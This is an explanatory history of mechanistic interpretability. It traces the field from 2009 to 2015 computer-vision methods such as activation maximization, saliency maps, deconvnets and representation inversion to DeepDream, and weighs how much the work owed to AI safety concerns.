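# The origins of mechanistic interpretability in vision research and AI safety

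## Image classifiers, interpretability and two questions about origins

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out, part by part, what a trained neural network computes. Today it mostly concerns language models, but its first full programme analysed an image classifier, a program that receives a photograph and returns a label such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". The early tools came from academic computer vision. Several of the programme's leaders and some of its funders worried that advanced AI might do harm on a very large scale. Researchers still disagree about how much the field owes to computer vision and how much to AI safety, and the disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of what goes on inside an image classifier.

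### From pixels to class scores

To a computer, a colour photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A classifier turns that grid into a list of scores, one per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. It computes the scores in layers, each of which calculates new numbers from those in the layer before.

The unit of this arithmetic is the neuron. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation. In the networks that matter here the function is nearly always the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

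activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A network needs a nonlinear step between its layers, even one as simple as the ReLU. Without it, any number of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum of pixels, which cannot recognise much.

In most layers of an image network, a neuron receives only a small patch of the picture, and the network reuses the same weights at every position. For example, a patch of two by two grey pixels might have brightness 1 and 9 in the top row and 2 and 8 in the bottom row, so that it is dark on the left and bright on the right. A neuron with weights of −1 and +1 in each row and a bias of −5 computes −1 + 9 − 2 + 8 − 5 = 9, so its activation is 9. Swapping the two columns makes the sum −19, which the ReLU turns into 0. A patch of even grey also gives 0. This neuron therefore detects vertical edges with the bright side on the right, and sliding it across a photograph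 produces a map of where such edges lie. The sliding operation is called a convolution, the set of weights is a filter, and the map is a channel.

Real filters are larger, and above the first layer they take in every channel of the layer below, so later neurons can respond to combinations of what earlier ones detect. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron that detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of its patch with windows at the top. Between some convolutions, pooling layers shrink the maps by keeping only the largest number in each neighbourhood. The network ends with another set of weighted sums, one per class, and a last step that turns these scores into probabilities.

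### Two gradients

Training, rather than a programmer, sets the network's weights. It starts from random weights, runs labelled images through the network and measures how wrong the answers are with a single number, the loss. The gradient lists, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight went up a little. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass from the output to the input. Training then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times.

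Backpropagation can compute slopes for the pixels just as easily as for the weights. Raising the edge neuron's top-right weight by 1 raises its activation by 9, because that weight multiplies a pixel of brightness 9. Raising the top-right pixel by 1 raises the activation by only 1, because the weight on that pixel is 1. The gradient with respect to the weights is therefore the patch, (1, 9, 2, 8), and the gradient with respect to the input is the filter, (−1, 1, −1, 1). For a single neuron, the filter already shows how each pixel affects the activation. In a network with many layers, nobody can read off how a given pixel affects the score for "school bus", but the input gradient shows this for one photograph at a time.

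Most of the early visual methods rest on this second use. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explain that the procedure is much like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Repeatedly adjusting an image in the direction of the input gradient produces an artificial picture that strongly activates a chosen neuron or class score, a technique later researchers called feature visualization. Computing the gradient once for a real photograph, and shading each pixel by the size of its gradient, produces a saliency map.

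A slope only describes the effect of small changes, which limits what a saliency map can show. Simonyan and colleagues justify their map as a linear approximation to the class score, valid near the given photograph. This approximation can mislead, as the edge neuron shows. On the patch with its columns swapped, the sum is −19, so changing any pixel slightly leaves the activation at 0. The input gradient is therefore zero for all four pixels, although the neuron's output depends on all of them.

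### ImageNet, AlexNet and InceptionV1

It became worth studying how image classifiers work internally once they started to perform well, which they did in a competition based on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million hand-labelled photographs in over 20,000 categories. ImageNet's organisers ran the competition every year from 2010 to 2017, using a subset with 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. The usual measure was the top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct label is not among the program's five best guesses.

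In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, then at the University of Toronto, entered a convolutional network, later called AlexNet, in the ImageNet challenge. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that it had eight layers, five of them convolutional, and 60 million parameters (weights and biases), and that it trained in five to six days on two graphics cards. Its top-5 error was 15.3% (several later papers give 16.4%), against 26.2% for the runner-up. According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), AlexNet was the only deep-learning entry that year. Russakovsky and colleagues (2014) report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that the vast majority of entries a year later used deep convolutional networks. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, puts the winning error at 6.7%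 in 2014 and 2.25% in 2017, and a trained human's at about 5%.

Vision researchers had complained that such networks were opaque even before one outperformed their own methods. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall an example in a prologue they added when their paper was republished in 2017. They write that the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, because a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. This is the winning side's account, written years later, and the reviewers might describe the rejection differently. The objection, as recalled there, was a demand for understanding and had nothing to do with dangerous AI.

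The winner of the 2014 contest later became the main network studied in mechanistic interpretability. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), most of them at Google, named it GoogLeNet in *Going deeper with convolutions*, but it is now usually called InceptionV1. It has 22 layers with weights. Its characteristic component, the Inception module, applies 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters in parallel and joins their outputs. The last module produces 1,024 channels. The network averages each channel to a single number and computes 1,000 class scores from the averages. Szegedy and colleagues wanted accuracy on a tight computing budget, and did not list interpretability among their aims. They achieved that accuracy with a twelfth of AlexNet's parameters.

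AlexNet's creators counted 650,000 neurons in their network, while the researchers who later studied InceptionV1 counted about 10,000 in that network, but the two counts follow different conventions. A filter gives one activation at each position in the image. The AlexNet count treats every position as a separate neuron, while the InceptionV1 count includes each filter once. InceptionV1's first layer, for example, has 64 filters at 112 × 112 positions, so its 64 neurons would be about 800,000 under the AlexNet convention. The smaller count makes sense for interpretability, since copies of a filter detect the same thing in different places, and a few persistent people can examine 10,000 neurons.

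### Reverse engineering and the AI safety community

A saliency map marks the pixels that a score is sensitive to, but it does not explain how the network gets from those pixels to the score. Mechanistic interpretability originally meant explaining this by reverse-engineering the weights and activations into algorithms that a person can follow. The term comes from the later work on InceptionV1, and its meaning has since loosened. Chris Olah, who led that work, compared neurons to the variables in a program and weights to its instructions in a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. On this analogy, a reader who knows what the variables hold can begin to understand the code.

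Some definitions also refer to researchers' aims. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, distinguish the field by its ambition to reverse-engineer networks comprehensively and by its strong motivation towards AI safety. This definition is awkward for a historian because it assumes that the field is motivated by safety, which is something a history needs to investigate. It would exclude the work of a vision researcher who did the same analysis out of curiosity. It may still be a fair description of many people in the field in 2024.

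When AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012, the AI safety community was small and few of its members worked in computer vision. Its main institutions were the Singularity Institute in California, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, an online forum, and the community overlapped with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. Its members worried that a system far more capable than people might pursue goals its makers never intended. Their research was largely philosophy, forecasting and mathematics about idealised agents, and little of it involved trained neural networks.

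### Whose methods, and whose reasons

People arguing over credit for mechanistic interpretability tend to confuse two questions: whose methods and findings it built on, and why its founders and funders did the work. The methods and the motives can have entirely separate sources. A researcher might take every tool from vision laboratories and use it for a purpose that no vision laboratory shared, or might join a safety organisation and continue doing vision science much as before.

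Methods are the easiest inheritance to trace, because one can check whether later work reuses an equation, a piece of code or a trained network, and authors usually cite their predecessors. Simonyan and colleagues credit the idea of optimising an image to a 2009 report by Dumitru Erhan and others at the University of Montreal. Olah and colleagues call their work on InceptionV1 indebted to Alex Mordvintsev's early explorations of vision models, and they trace several of their tests of a neuron to visual neuroscience. Such evidence helps answer the question of methods but hardly helps with the question of motives, since borrowing a tool does not reveal the borrower's purpose. It is also an imperfect record of influence, because people sometimes cite work out of courtesy or forget ideas they picked up from colleagues in conversation.

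That is one reason to look at people's training and workplaces, which show what ideas and colleagues they had access to. Olah spent four years at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, then led the interpretability team at OpenAI and later helped start Anthropic. Olah therefore worked first in mainstream machine learning and then at organisations with a declared interest in safety. But employees may not share their employer's aims. Sorting people by education into vision academics and safety researchers also doesn't work for Olah, the central figure, who has no university degree.

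Funding records are easy to over-interpret. Simonyan and colleagues thank the European Research Council for its VisRec grant and NVIDIA for donating a graphics card. The grant is good evidence that a public research funder supported the work, but it does not establish what the three researchers personally wanted to find out, and the card establishes even less. A funder's published reason for a grant is evidence about the funder. Salaries are harder to interpret because companies seldom publish their reasons for paying one research team rather than another. Financial records also cannot establish whether someone would have done the work without the money.

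The most direct evidence of motive is the reasons people gave at the time. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus gave an engineer's reason in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), writing that without a clear understanding of how these networks work, improving them comes down to trial and error. In 2020, Olah and five colleagues made a natural scientist's case, taking the microscope and the discovery of the cell as their models, without appealing to AI risk. Some of the six may still have had AI risk in mind, since people give the reasons they expect their audience to accept. Likewise, an applicant who cites AI risk to a funder worried about AI may have had other motives.

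A person can have several motives at once, so it is probably a mistake to ask which of Olah's was the real one. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers addressing large global problems, Olah expressed curiosity about how networks do things that nobody can program directly, worry about deploying systems whose failures nobody can anticipate, and an aesthetic preference for a future in which people still understand the world they live in.

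Reasons given years later are weaker evidence than reasons given at the time, because people make their pasts seem more coherent than they were, often without meaning to, and others do it for them. Olah gave these reasons in 2021, after moving to a company focused on safety, to an audience that cares about AI risk. The host, Rob Wiblin, introduced the previous eight years of Olah's career as a contribution to solving "the AI alignment problem in one form or another", a description that covers a good deal of work on visualizing image networks. (Olah, in reply, disclaimed having a very confident take on safety.) A later account gains weight when an older document agrees with it, and Olah co-authored one, the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper shows that Olah was interested in safety by then, but not that this interest motivated the work on image networks.

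## How vision researchers looked inside image networks, 2009 to 2015

Between 2009 and 2015, academic researchers in computer vision and machine learning developed most of the basic techniques for examining the inside of an image network. They usually studied one unit at a time, looking for what made it respond, as neuroscientists had been doing with neurons in animals for half a century.

### The debt to visual neuroscience

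In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, then at Johns Hopkins University, recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats while showing the animals patterns on a screen. Many cells barely reacted to diffuse light but fired rapidly when a bar or edge at a particular angle appeared in a particular part of the visual field, called the cell's receptive field. The pattern that makes a cell fire most is called its preferred stimulus. Rotating the bar in steps and plotting the firing rate against the angle gives a tuning curve, which shows the cell's preferred angle and how selective the cell is. Hubel and Wiesel also described complex cells, which respond to a bar at the right angle anywhere within the receptive field.

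Early work on deep networks borrowed openly from neuroscience. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues compare their study of single units to neuroscientists' study of single neurons, and concede that both have limits. They describe some of their units as resembling complex cells, and hope to compare others with the higher levels of the visual cortex. A Stanford web page, *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances*, cites both their work and a 2006 analysis of receptive fields by Pietro Berkes and Laurenz Wiskott. It shows each unit's optimal stimulus and the ways that stimulus can vary, much as a tuning curve does for a cell.

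The circuits work continued to borrow from visual neuroscience. Olah and colleagues describe three of their tests as classic methods of that field: collecting the photographs that activate a neuron most, testing it with synthetic images, and plotting tuning curves. They also credit the vision scientist Brian Wandell with pressing them in 2019 about tuning curves and families of related neurons.

Artificial networks are much easier to experiment on than the cats Hubel and Wiesel studied. They had to guess which patterns to show the cats, but a program can use backpropagation to search for the image that most strongly activates an artificial neuron.

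### Optimising an image

Erhan and three colleagues at the University of Montreal called this search activation maximization. They wrote it as

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values, h(x) is the total input to the unit, including its bias, and ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. Fixing ‖x‖ at a number ρ stops the search from raising the activation forever by increasing the contrast. For a neuron in the first layer, the solution is the filter itself, scaled so that ‖x‖ = ρ. For the edge neuron with weights −1 and +1 in each row, the solution would be a patch that is dark on the left and bright on the right.

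Later layers have no such shortcut, so Erhan and colleagues started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the image along the gradient to increase the activation. After each step they rescaled the image to the average vector length of the training images, and they stopped when the activation had almost stopped rising. They used two kinds of network popular before AlexNet, deep belief nets and stacked denoising autoencoders, trained without labels on handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels and natural image patches of 12 × 12.

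Searches for the image that most activated a given unit started from nine different random images and mostly arrived at roughly the same picture. This surprised the team, because the activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function that could have many separate peaks. Units trained on digits produced shapes like pieces of digits, and some of those trained on natural patches produced corners. When the team tested each optimised pattern on all the units, it mostly activated the one it came from. But on patches of 20 × 20 pixels the search no longer settled on a single picture, and the team suspected that the method had worked earlier only because the data were so simple.

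Simonyan and colleagues, at Oxford, applied the idea in 2013 to a classifier much like AlexNet. They maximized the score S for a class c, minus a penalty on the size of the image I:

arg max S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

λ sets the weight of the penalty. They used the raw class score rather than the probability because a search can raise the probability of "goose" just by lowering the scores of the other 999 classes. The resulting pictures showed several aspects of a class scattered over one image. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, later called them only "slightly discernible".

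But the gradient leads to extreme pixel values and fine repetitive patterns that activate a unit strongly without looking like anything recognizable. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggested a cause. Among first-layer edge filters, they measured an average activation of about 90 for the five that detect the broadest patterns and 5.4 for the five that detect the finest. A second-layer neuron that uses both kinds therefore probably needs larger weights on the fine filters. Backpropagation multiplies by the same weights, so the gradient at the pixels would contain too much fine detail.

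Their remedy was to clean up the image after every step:

x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

In this update a is the unit's activation, η is the step size and r is the clean-up. It combined up to four operations, which shrink all pixel values slightly, blur the image, set the faintest pixels to zero, and set to zero those that contribute least to the activation. The team ran 300 random combinations of settings and picked four that gave recognisable pictures in different styles. With these, they report, one can nearly always guess which class a set of images represents. (Google's DeepDream pictures, made the same year, also came from optimising an image.)

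A survey, *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), objects that interpreting visualizations is subjective and usually rests on visual inspection by the people who invented the method. The objection has some force here, because if researchers choose their settings to make the pictures look natural, the pictures may make a network seem more like human vision than it is. Yosinski and colleagues partly answered this by pointing out that some of their images, such as those of beetles, have organised structure spanning more than 100 pixels. Blurring and clipping contain no information about the shape of a beetle, so that structure must come from the network. This answer works for large shapes but is less convincing for smoothness or colour, which the clean-up does affect. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey of the methods that followed,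 still credits the Montreal group with introducing the problem.

### Saliency maps

The second method of Simonyan and colleagues concerns one real photograph, I₀. For each pixel they computed the slope of the class score in red, green and blue and kept the largest absolute value:

M(i, j) = max over colours of |∂S_c/∂I(i, j, colour)|, evaluated at I₀

A tiny made-up classifier shows the calculation. Its input is four grey pixels, a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, with brightness a = 2, b = 6, c = 5 and d = 1. Three neurons feed one class score:

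P = max(0, b − a) = 4

Q = max(0, d − c) = 0

R = max(0, b + c − 8) = 3

S = 3P + 2Q − R = 12 + 0 − 3 = 9

Backpropagation starts with the slopes of the score with respect to the neurons P, Q and R, which are 3, 2 and −1. Q is off, so small changes to its inputs have no effect. Pixel a acts only through P, so its slope is 3 × (−1) = −3. Pixel b acts through both P and R, so its slope is 3 − 1 = 2. Pixel c acts through R and has slope −1, and pixel d has slope 0. The saliency map shows the absolute values of these slopes, with 3 and 2 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row. Brightening a from 2 to 3 confirms its entry, because P falls to 3 and the score falls by 3, to 6.

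Taking absolute values discards the sign, so the map marks pixel a most strongly even though brightening it lowers the class score. The map also applies only to this image. If d were 7 instead of 1, Q would switch on, the score would be 13, and the bottom row of the map would change from 1 and 0 to 3 and 2.

Simonyan and colleagues expected the salient pixels in real photographs to lie on the object, and they tested this by entering the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, in which a program must name an object and draw a box around it. They took the most salient 5% of pixels as samples of the object and the least salient 30% as samples of the background. A standard segmentation program then used the colours of these samples to outline the object. Their top-5 error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had trained for localisation, whereas the Oxford network had learned only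 from image labels. The group's own entry from the year before had used full supervision and had a higher error of 50.0%.

This is decent evidence that salient pixels tend to lie on the right object. But the result is partly due to the segmentation program, which the team added because a saliency map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object.

*Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe's 2024 history of the term "mechanistic", describes gradient-based saliency as the dominant interpretability method in computer vision when Olah's circuits work appeared in 2020. Olah has said that the word was meant to distinguish that work from saliency methods. The Oxford paper contributed to the later field both by bringing image optimisation to ImageNet classifiers and by popularising saliency, the approach that circuits researchers wanted to move away from.

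### Deconvolution and the changes to AlexNet

A month before the Oxford paper, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University released *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, which traces a single activation back to the pixels responsible for it. They ran a photograph through the network, chose one activation and set all others in its layer to zero. They then went down through the layers with what they called a deconvnet, which undoes each operation approximately:

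1. Unpooling puts each value back where the largest number in its neighbourhood had been. The forward pass records these positions, called switches.
2. Rectification replaces negative values with zero.
3. Filtering applies the same filters as the forward pass, flipped vertically and horizontally.

The result is a picture of the structures in that photograph that produced the activation. For each channel they showed the nine strongest examples.

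Simonyan and colleagues proved that this procedure is the same as computing a gradient, except at the ReLU. The gradient blocks the signal wherever a neuron was off in the forward pass, while the deconvnet blocks it wherever the returning signal is negative. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced a third rule, guided backpropagation, which blocks it in either case. In the four-pixel classifier, the three rules send back the following signals, ignoring overall scale.

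| Neuron | Activation | Slope of the score | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Q | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| R | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The deconvnet's picture would include pixels c and d because of Q, a neuron that contributed nothing to the score for this image. It would leave out R, which lowered the score. The switches also carry some of the photograph's layout into the picture, because they come from the photograph. *Striving for Simplicity* reports that in a network without max-pooling, which therefore has no switches, the method fails to produce sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers. More variants followed, and Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues classified them and collected them in a software library in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016).

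Zeiler and Fergus found that, in a network similar to AlexNet, the second layer responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varying poses. For one fifth-layer channel, the nine photographs seemed to have little in common until the deconvnet pictures showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

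They also used the pictures to diagnose AlexNet. Its first-layer filters were a mixture of very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between. Pictures from its second layer contained artefacts, which they attributed to the first layer's stride, the distance a filter moves between positions. They reduced the first layer's filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and its stride from 4 to 2. Top-5 error on the validation images fell from 18.1% for their replica of AlexNet to 16.5% for the new network.

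This became the standard example of a practical benefit from interpretability, and two years later Yosinski and colleagues cited it as a reason to expect more. The example is real, but the comparison with AlexNet is confounded, because the new network also had full connections in three layers where AlexNet, split across two graphics cards, had only partial ones. No one tested whether trial and error would have found the smaller filters just as quickly.

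In another experiment, which needed no gradients, they slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. Covering a Pomeranian's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and if a ball was still visible, the prediction became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active channel in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's prediction depended most on the wheel. Knowing what a strongly active channel responds to is therefore not enough to explain the network's prediction.

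### Reconstructing a photograph from its code

Instead of looking at a single activation, one can look at a whole layer and find out how much of the photograph survives there. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, did this by searching for a new image with nearly the same activations as the original. If Φ(x) is the list of all activations in a layer for image x, and x₀ is the original, they minimised

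‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² / ‖Φ(x₀)‖² + λR(x)

The first term measures the mismatch between the two lists. The second, R, penalises both extreme pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels, to steer the search towards images that could be photographs. The search began from noise and used nothing from the original except its list.

In a close copy of AlexNet, images reconstructed from the convolutional layers were all recognisable, but they grew fuzzier with depth. Reconstructions from the last layers, which have no spatial grid, were jumbles of the right parts. A photograph of a flamingo produced several flamingos, or pieces of flamingo, at different places and sizes. The last layer responds to these images in nearly the same way as to the original, so it has kept the information needed to identify a flamingo but lost the bird's position.

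The pictures depend heavily on the penalties. For the last layer, Mahendran and Vedaldi chose a strong smoothness penalty because it gave more interpretable pictures, although the mismatch averaged 8.5%, compared with 5.3% for a penalty a hundred times weaker. They report that with a much weaker penalty the reconstructions barely resembled natural images. Many quite different images produce almost the same activations, and the strong penalty favours those that people can recognise, such as the published flamingos.

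Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to reconstruct images from the first network's activations. It recovered colours and rough outlines from the higher layers and even from the final class probabilities. Some of that detail may reflect what the second network had learned about photographs in general.

Mahendran and Vedaldi said that their method reveals what information a layer preserves, while the deconvnet concerns how the network obtains a certain output. They also said they planned to find groups of neurons that encode object parts and to "establish sub-networks that capture different details of the image". This plan, which came from a vision laboratory more than five years before the circuits articles, is close to the later idea of a circuit.

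### Object detectors in a scene classifier

It was still unclear whether single neurons represented anything a person would name. To study this in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues at MIT trained a network with AlexNet's design on 2.4 million photographs. The photographs were labeled with 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, but the objects in them were not labeled.

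They first simplified the photographs, a strategy they took from studies of human recognition and from Keiji Tanaka's work on the inferior temporal cortex, a higher visual area of the brain. They repeatedly removed the segment whose removal least lowered the network's score for the correct category, until the network misclassified the image. The simplified bedroom images still included the bed in 87% of cases, but a window in only 21%.

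Next they measured each unit's receptive field by covering a small square of a photograph, at about 5,000 positions in turn, and recording how much the unit's activation changed. A unit in the last pooling layer could depend on a region 195 pixels wide, but the region that noticeably affected its activation averaged 72 pixels. Crowd workers then looked at the 60 image regions that activated each unit most, named their common theme and marked the exceptions. In each layer, about 60% of units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their regions.

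By these labels, 141 of the 256 units in the last pooling layer detected objects, including 15 for buildings, 9 for people and 6 for lamps. The number of detectors for a type of object correlated more strongly with how often it was the most useful object for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how common it was in a set of annotated scenes (0.54). The network apparently developed detectors for the objects that helped with its task.

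Using outsiders to name the themes improved on the usual practice of researchers interpreting their own pictures. But the workers saw only the strongest responses, which can mislead. In 2015 Yosinski and colleagues also presented a program that displays every channel of a network live as someone moves objects in front of a webcam. With it they found a channel that responded most strongly to dog faces but also responded to flowers on a blanket, although none of the nine photographs that activated it most contained flowers. Another channel detected faces of people, cats and lions, although ImageNet has no class for faces.

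The live display also showed that when nothing from the 1,000 classes was in view, camera noise alone made the class probabilities fluctuate, while the last convolutional layer stayed much steadier.

Yosinski and colleagues concluded that the later convolutional layers are more "local" than they had expected, meaning that a single channel often represents one recognisable thing. In a distributed code, a pattern across many channels would represent each thing, and a single channel would mean little on its own.

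### Do different networks learn the same features?

Cataloguing one network's detectors would be of little general interest if they were accidents of its random starting weights. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of a slightly modified AlexNet that differed only in those weights. All four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy.

They recorded every neuron's activations on the ImageNet validation photographs and calculated the correlation between each neuron in one network and each neuron in the same layer of another. Many neurons had close counterparts, but 17% of those in the first layer had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers and fell to 75% in the fifth.

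If a neuron had no counterpart in the second network, that network might not have learned the feature, or might have spread it over several neurons. To distinguish these cases, Li and colleagues predicted each neuron's activation from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network, with a penalty that drove most weights to zero. Good predictions took an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that the first two layers mix a local code with a slightly distributed one. In layers three to five the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the team did not know why.

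The evidence for shared features was therefore good in the layers near the pixels and weak in the layers with the most interesting detectors. Olah and colleagues cite convergent learning as a forerunner of their own claim that similar features form in different networks, but also point out that a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would be highly correlated across photographs and still be different features. Li and colleagues also mentioned neurons that respond to both wheels and faces, and proposed using their matching methods to find out why these arise. The circuits researchers later called such neurons polysemantic.

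### Stated aims and funders

| Work | What the researchers said it was for | Support they acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Erhan and colleagues | Understanding how and why deep networks work | None listed |
| *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* | Understanding why the networks perform well and how to improve them | US National Science Foundation, Microsoft Research, a Sloan Fellowship |
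| Simonyan and colleagues | Understanding what a classifier captures about visual appearance; locating objects | European Research Council, NVIDIA |
| Mahendran and Vedaldi | Understanding image representations designed largely by experiment | None listed in 2014 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Continued progress in computer vision; recognising scenes and objects with one network | National Science Foundation, US Office of Naval Research, MIT, Google, Xerox, NVIDIA |
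| Yosinski and colleagues | Helping people understand, debug and improve their models | A NASA fellowship |
| Li and colleagues | Understanding networks in order to design better ones | NASA, US Army Research Office, National Science Foundation, NVIDIA |

Mahendran and Vedaldi's follow-up, *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015), acknowledges the European Research Council and the oil company BP.

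None of the seven papers in the table mentions risks from advanced AI. Yosinski and colleagues come closest when they discuss images that fool classifiers, but they treat these images as an obstacle to making good visualizations. Li and colleagues expected better understanding to lead to "more capable models" and counted this as a benefit.

The researchers said they wanted better classifiers and were curious about why the existing ones succeeded, and those reasons are enough to explain the work. Their funders were the usual public agencies, military research offices and companies that supported computer vision. Their papers don't discuss risks from advanced AI, but that alone proves little about their private views, since vision papers rarely had reason to raise the subject. Still, unless letters or later recollections show otherwise, there is no reason to think that worry about advanced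 AI played a part in inventing these methods.

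## DeepDream and the first safety connections at Google Brain, 2012 to 2016

In June 2015, three people at Google published pictures in which clouds turned into animals and horizons filled with pagodas. They made them by optimising images, a method academic vision researchers had used for several years. But one of the three, Chris Olah, had friends who worried about advanced AI, and a year later he was one of two lead authors of a paper on AI safety. For Olah, unlike the earlier researchers, there is some reason to ask whether such worries influenced his work.

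### A late-night experiment in Zurich

Alexander Mordvintsev, who made the first of these pictures, was a computer vision engineer who grew up in St Petersburg. The historian of science Arthur I. Miller writes in *DeepDream*, an article based partly on interviews, that Google's Zurich office had assigned Mordvintsev to SafeSearch. That team keeps spam and pornography out of search results and has nothing to do with AI safety. His job did not include studying the inside of neural networks, but Google let its engineers spend up to a fifth of their time on other projects related to the company.

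According to Miller, Mordvintsev was following up papers from Oxford, apparently Mahendran and Vedaldi's on reconstructing a photograph from a layer's activations. Just after midnight on 18 May 2015, he woke up thinking there was an intruder in the apartment. There was none, but while he stood in the living room an idea came together, and he sat down to program it. He tried it on the cat from a photograph of a cat and a beagle. The resulting animal had a second pair of eyes on its head, another pair on its haunches and dog features in many other places. He posted some pictures on an internal website, expecting nobody to notice for a while, but it was still afternoon at Google's headquarters in California, and the pictures spread quickly.

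*DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years* (Bailey, 2019) gives a slightly different account. Mordvintsev recalls waking from a nightmare and trying, at 2 a.m., an experiment he had been considering "for quite a while". He wanted the network to increase a photograph's resolution by adding detail, and it added details he had not expected. Bailey also reproduces one of the early pictures, dated 16 May, two days before Miller's night of discovery, so the work probably took longer than the story suggests. Both versions rest on what Mordvintsev remembered years later, but in both he was curious about how networks work and wanted to try something technical, and neither mentions any concern about advanced AI.

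Erhan, Simonyan, Mahendran and their colleagues had all already kept a network's connections fixed and let the image change, which Miller presents as the great idea behind DeepDream. Mordvintsev differed from them by starting from an ordinary photograph and amplifying whatever a whole layer was already responding to.

### How DeepDream works

A DeepDream user picks only a layer, whereas activation maximization starts from a chosen neuron or class. The program runs a photograph through the network up to that layer. According to the tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, it then computes how each pixel affects the layer's activations and changes the pixels to increase them. It repeats these steps many times.

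Gradient ascent needs a single number to increase. Google's original code used half the sum of the squared activations:

L(x) = ½ Σ aᵢ(x)²

x ← x + η ∂L/∂x

Here x is the image, aᵢ is the activation of neuron i in the chosen layer, and η sets the step size. The code also rescaled the gradient at each step. The slope of L with respect to an activation is that activation, so the neurons that already respond most strongly have the most influence on how the image changes, while neurons that are off have none.

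The four-pixel classifier from the discussion of saliency maps shows the effect. Its pixels are a = 2, b = 6, c = 5 and d = 1, and its neurons are

P = max(0, b − a) = 4

Q = max(0, d − c) = 0

R = max(0, b + c − 8) = 3

Backpropagating from L gives a slope of −4 for pixel a, 4 + 3 = 7 for b, 3 for c and 0 for d. With η = 0.1, one step changes the pixels to 1.6, 6.7, 5.3 and 1. P rises from 4 to 5.1 and R from 3 to 4, while Q stays off. The next step will be larger because the slopes grew with the activations. R rises even though it lowers the class score in this classifier, because DeepDream does not use that score.

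Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, the Google blog post that introduced the technique to the public, put the instruction to the network as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the first step makes it look more like one, so the bird detectors respond more strongly on the next step, and eventually a detailed bird appears. (The post's title refers to the Inception design of the network.)

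What appears in the pictures depends on the chosen layer and the training data. Layers near the pixels add strokes and simple ornaments, and later layers add whole objects. The pictures are full of dogs because about 120 of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet competition are dog breeds. A network trained on MIT's photographs of scenes, like the one in which Zhou and colleagues had found object detectors, tended to produce buildings and landscapes instead.

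Mordvintsev also ran the procedure at several scales. A neuron responds to a patch with a fixed number of pixels, so if the program first shrinks the photograph, the patch covers more of the scene and the animal that appears there is larger. Combining the results from several scales puts large and small animals in one picture, which gives DeepDream images their fractal look. The three engineers also fed finished pictures back into the program, zooming in slightly each time, and could keep producing new images indefinitely, even when they started from random noise.

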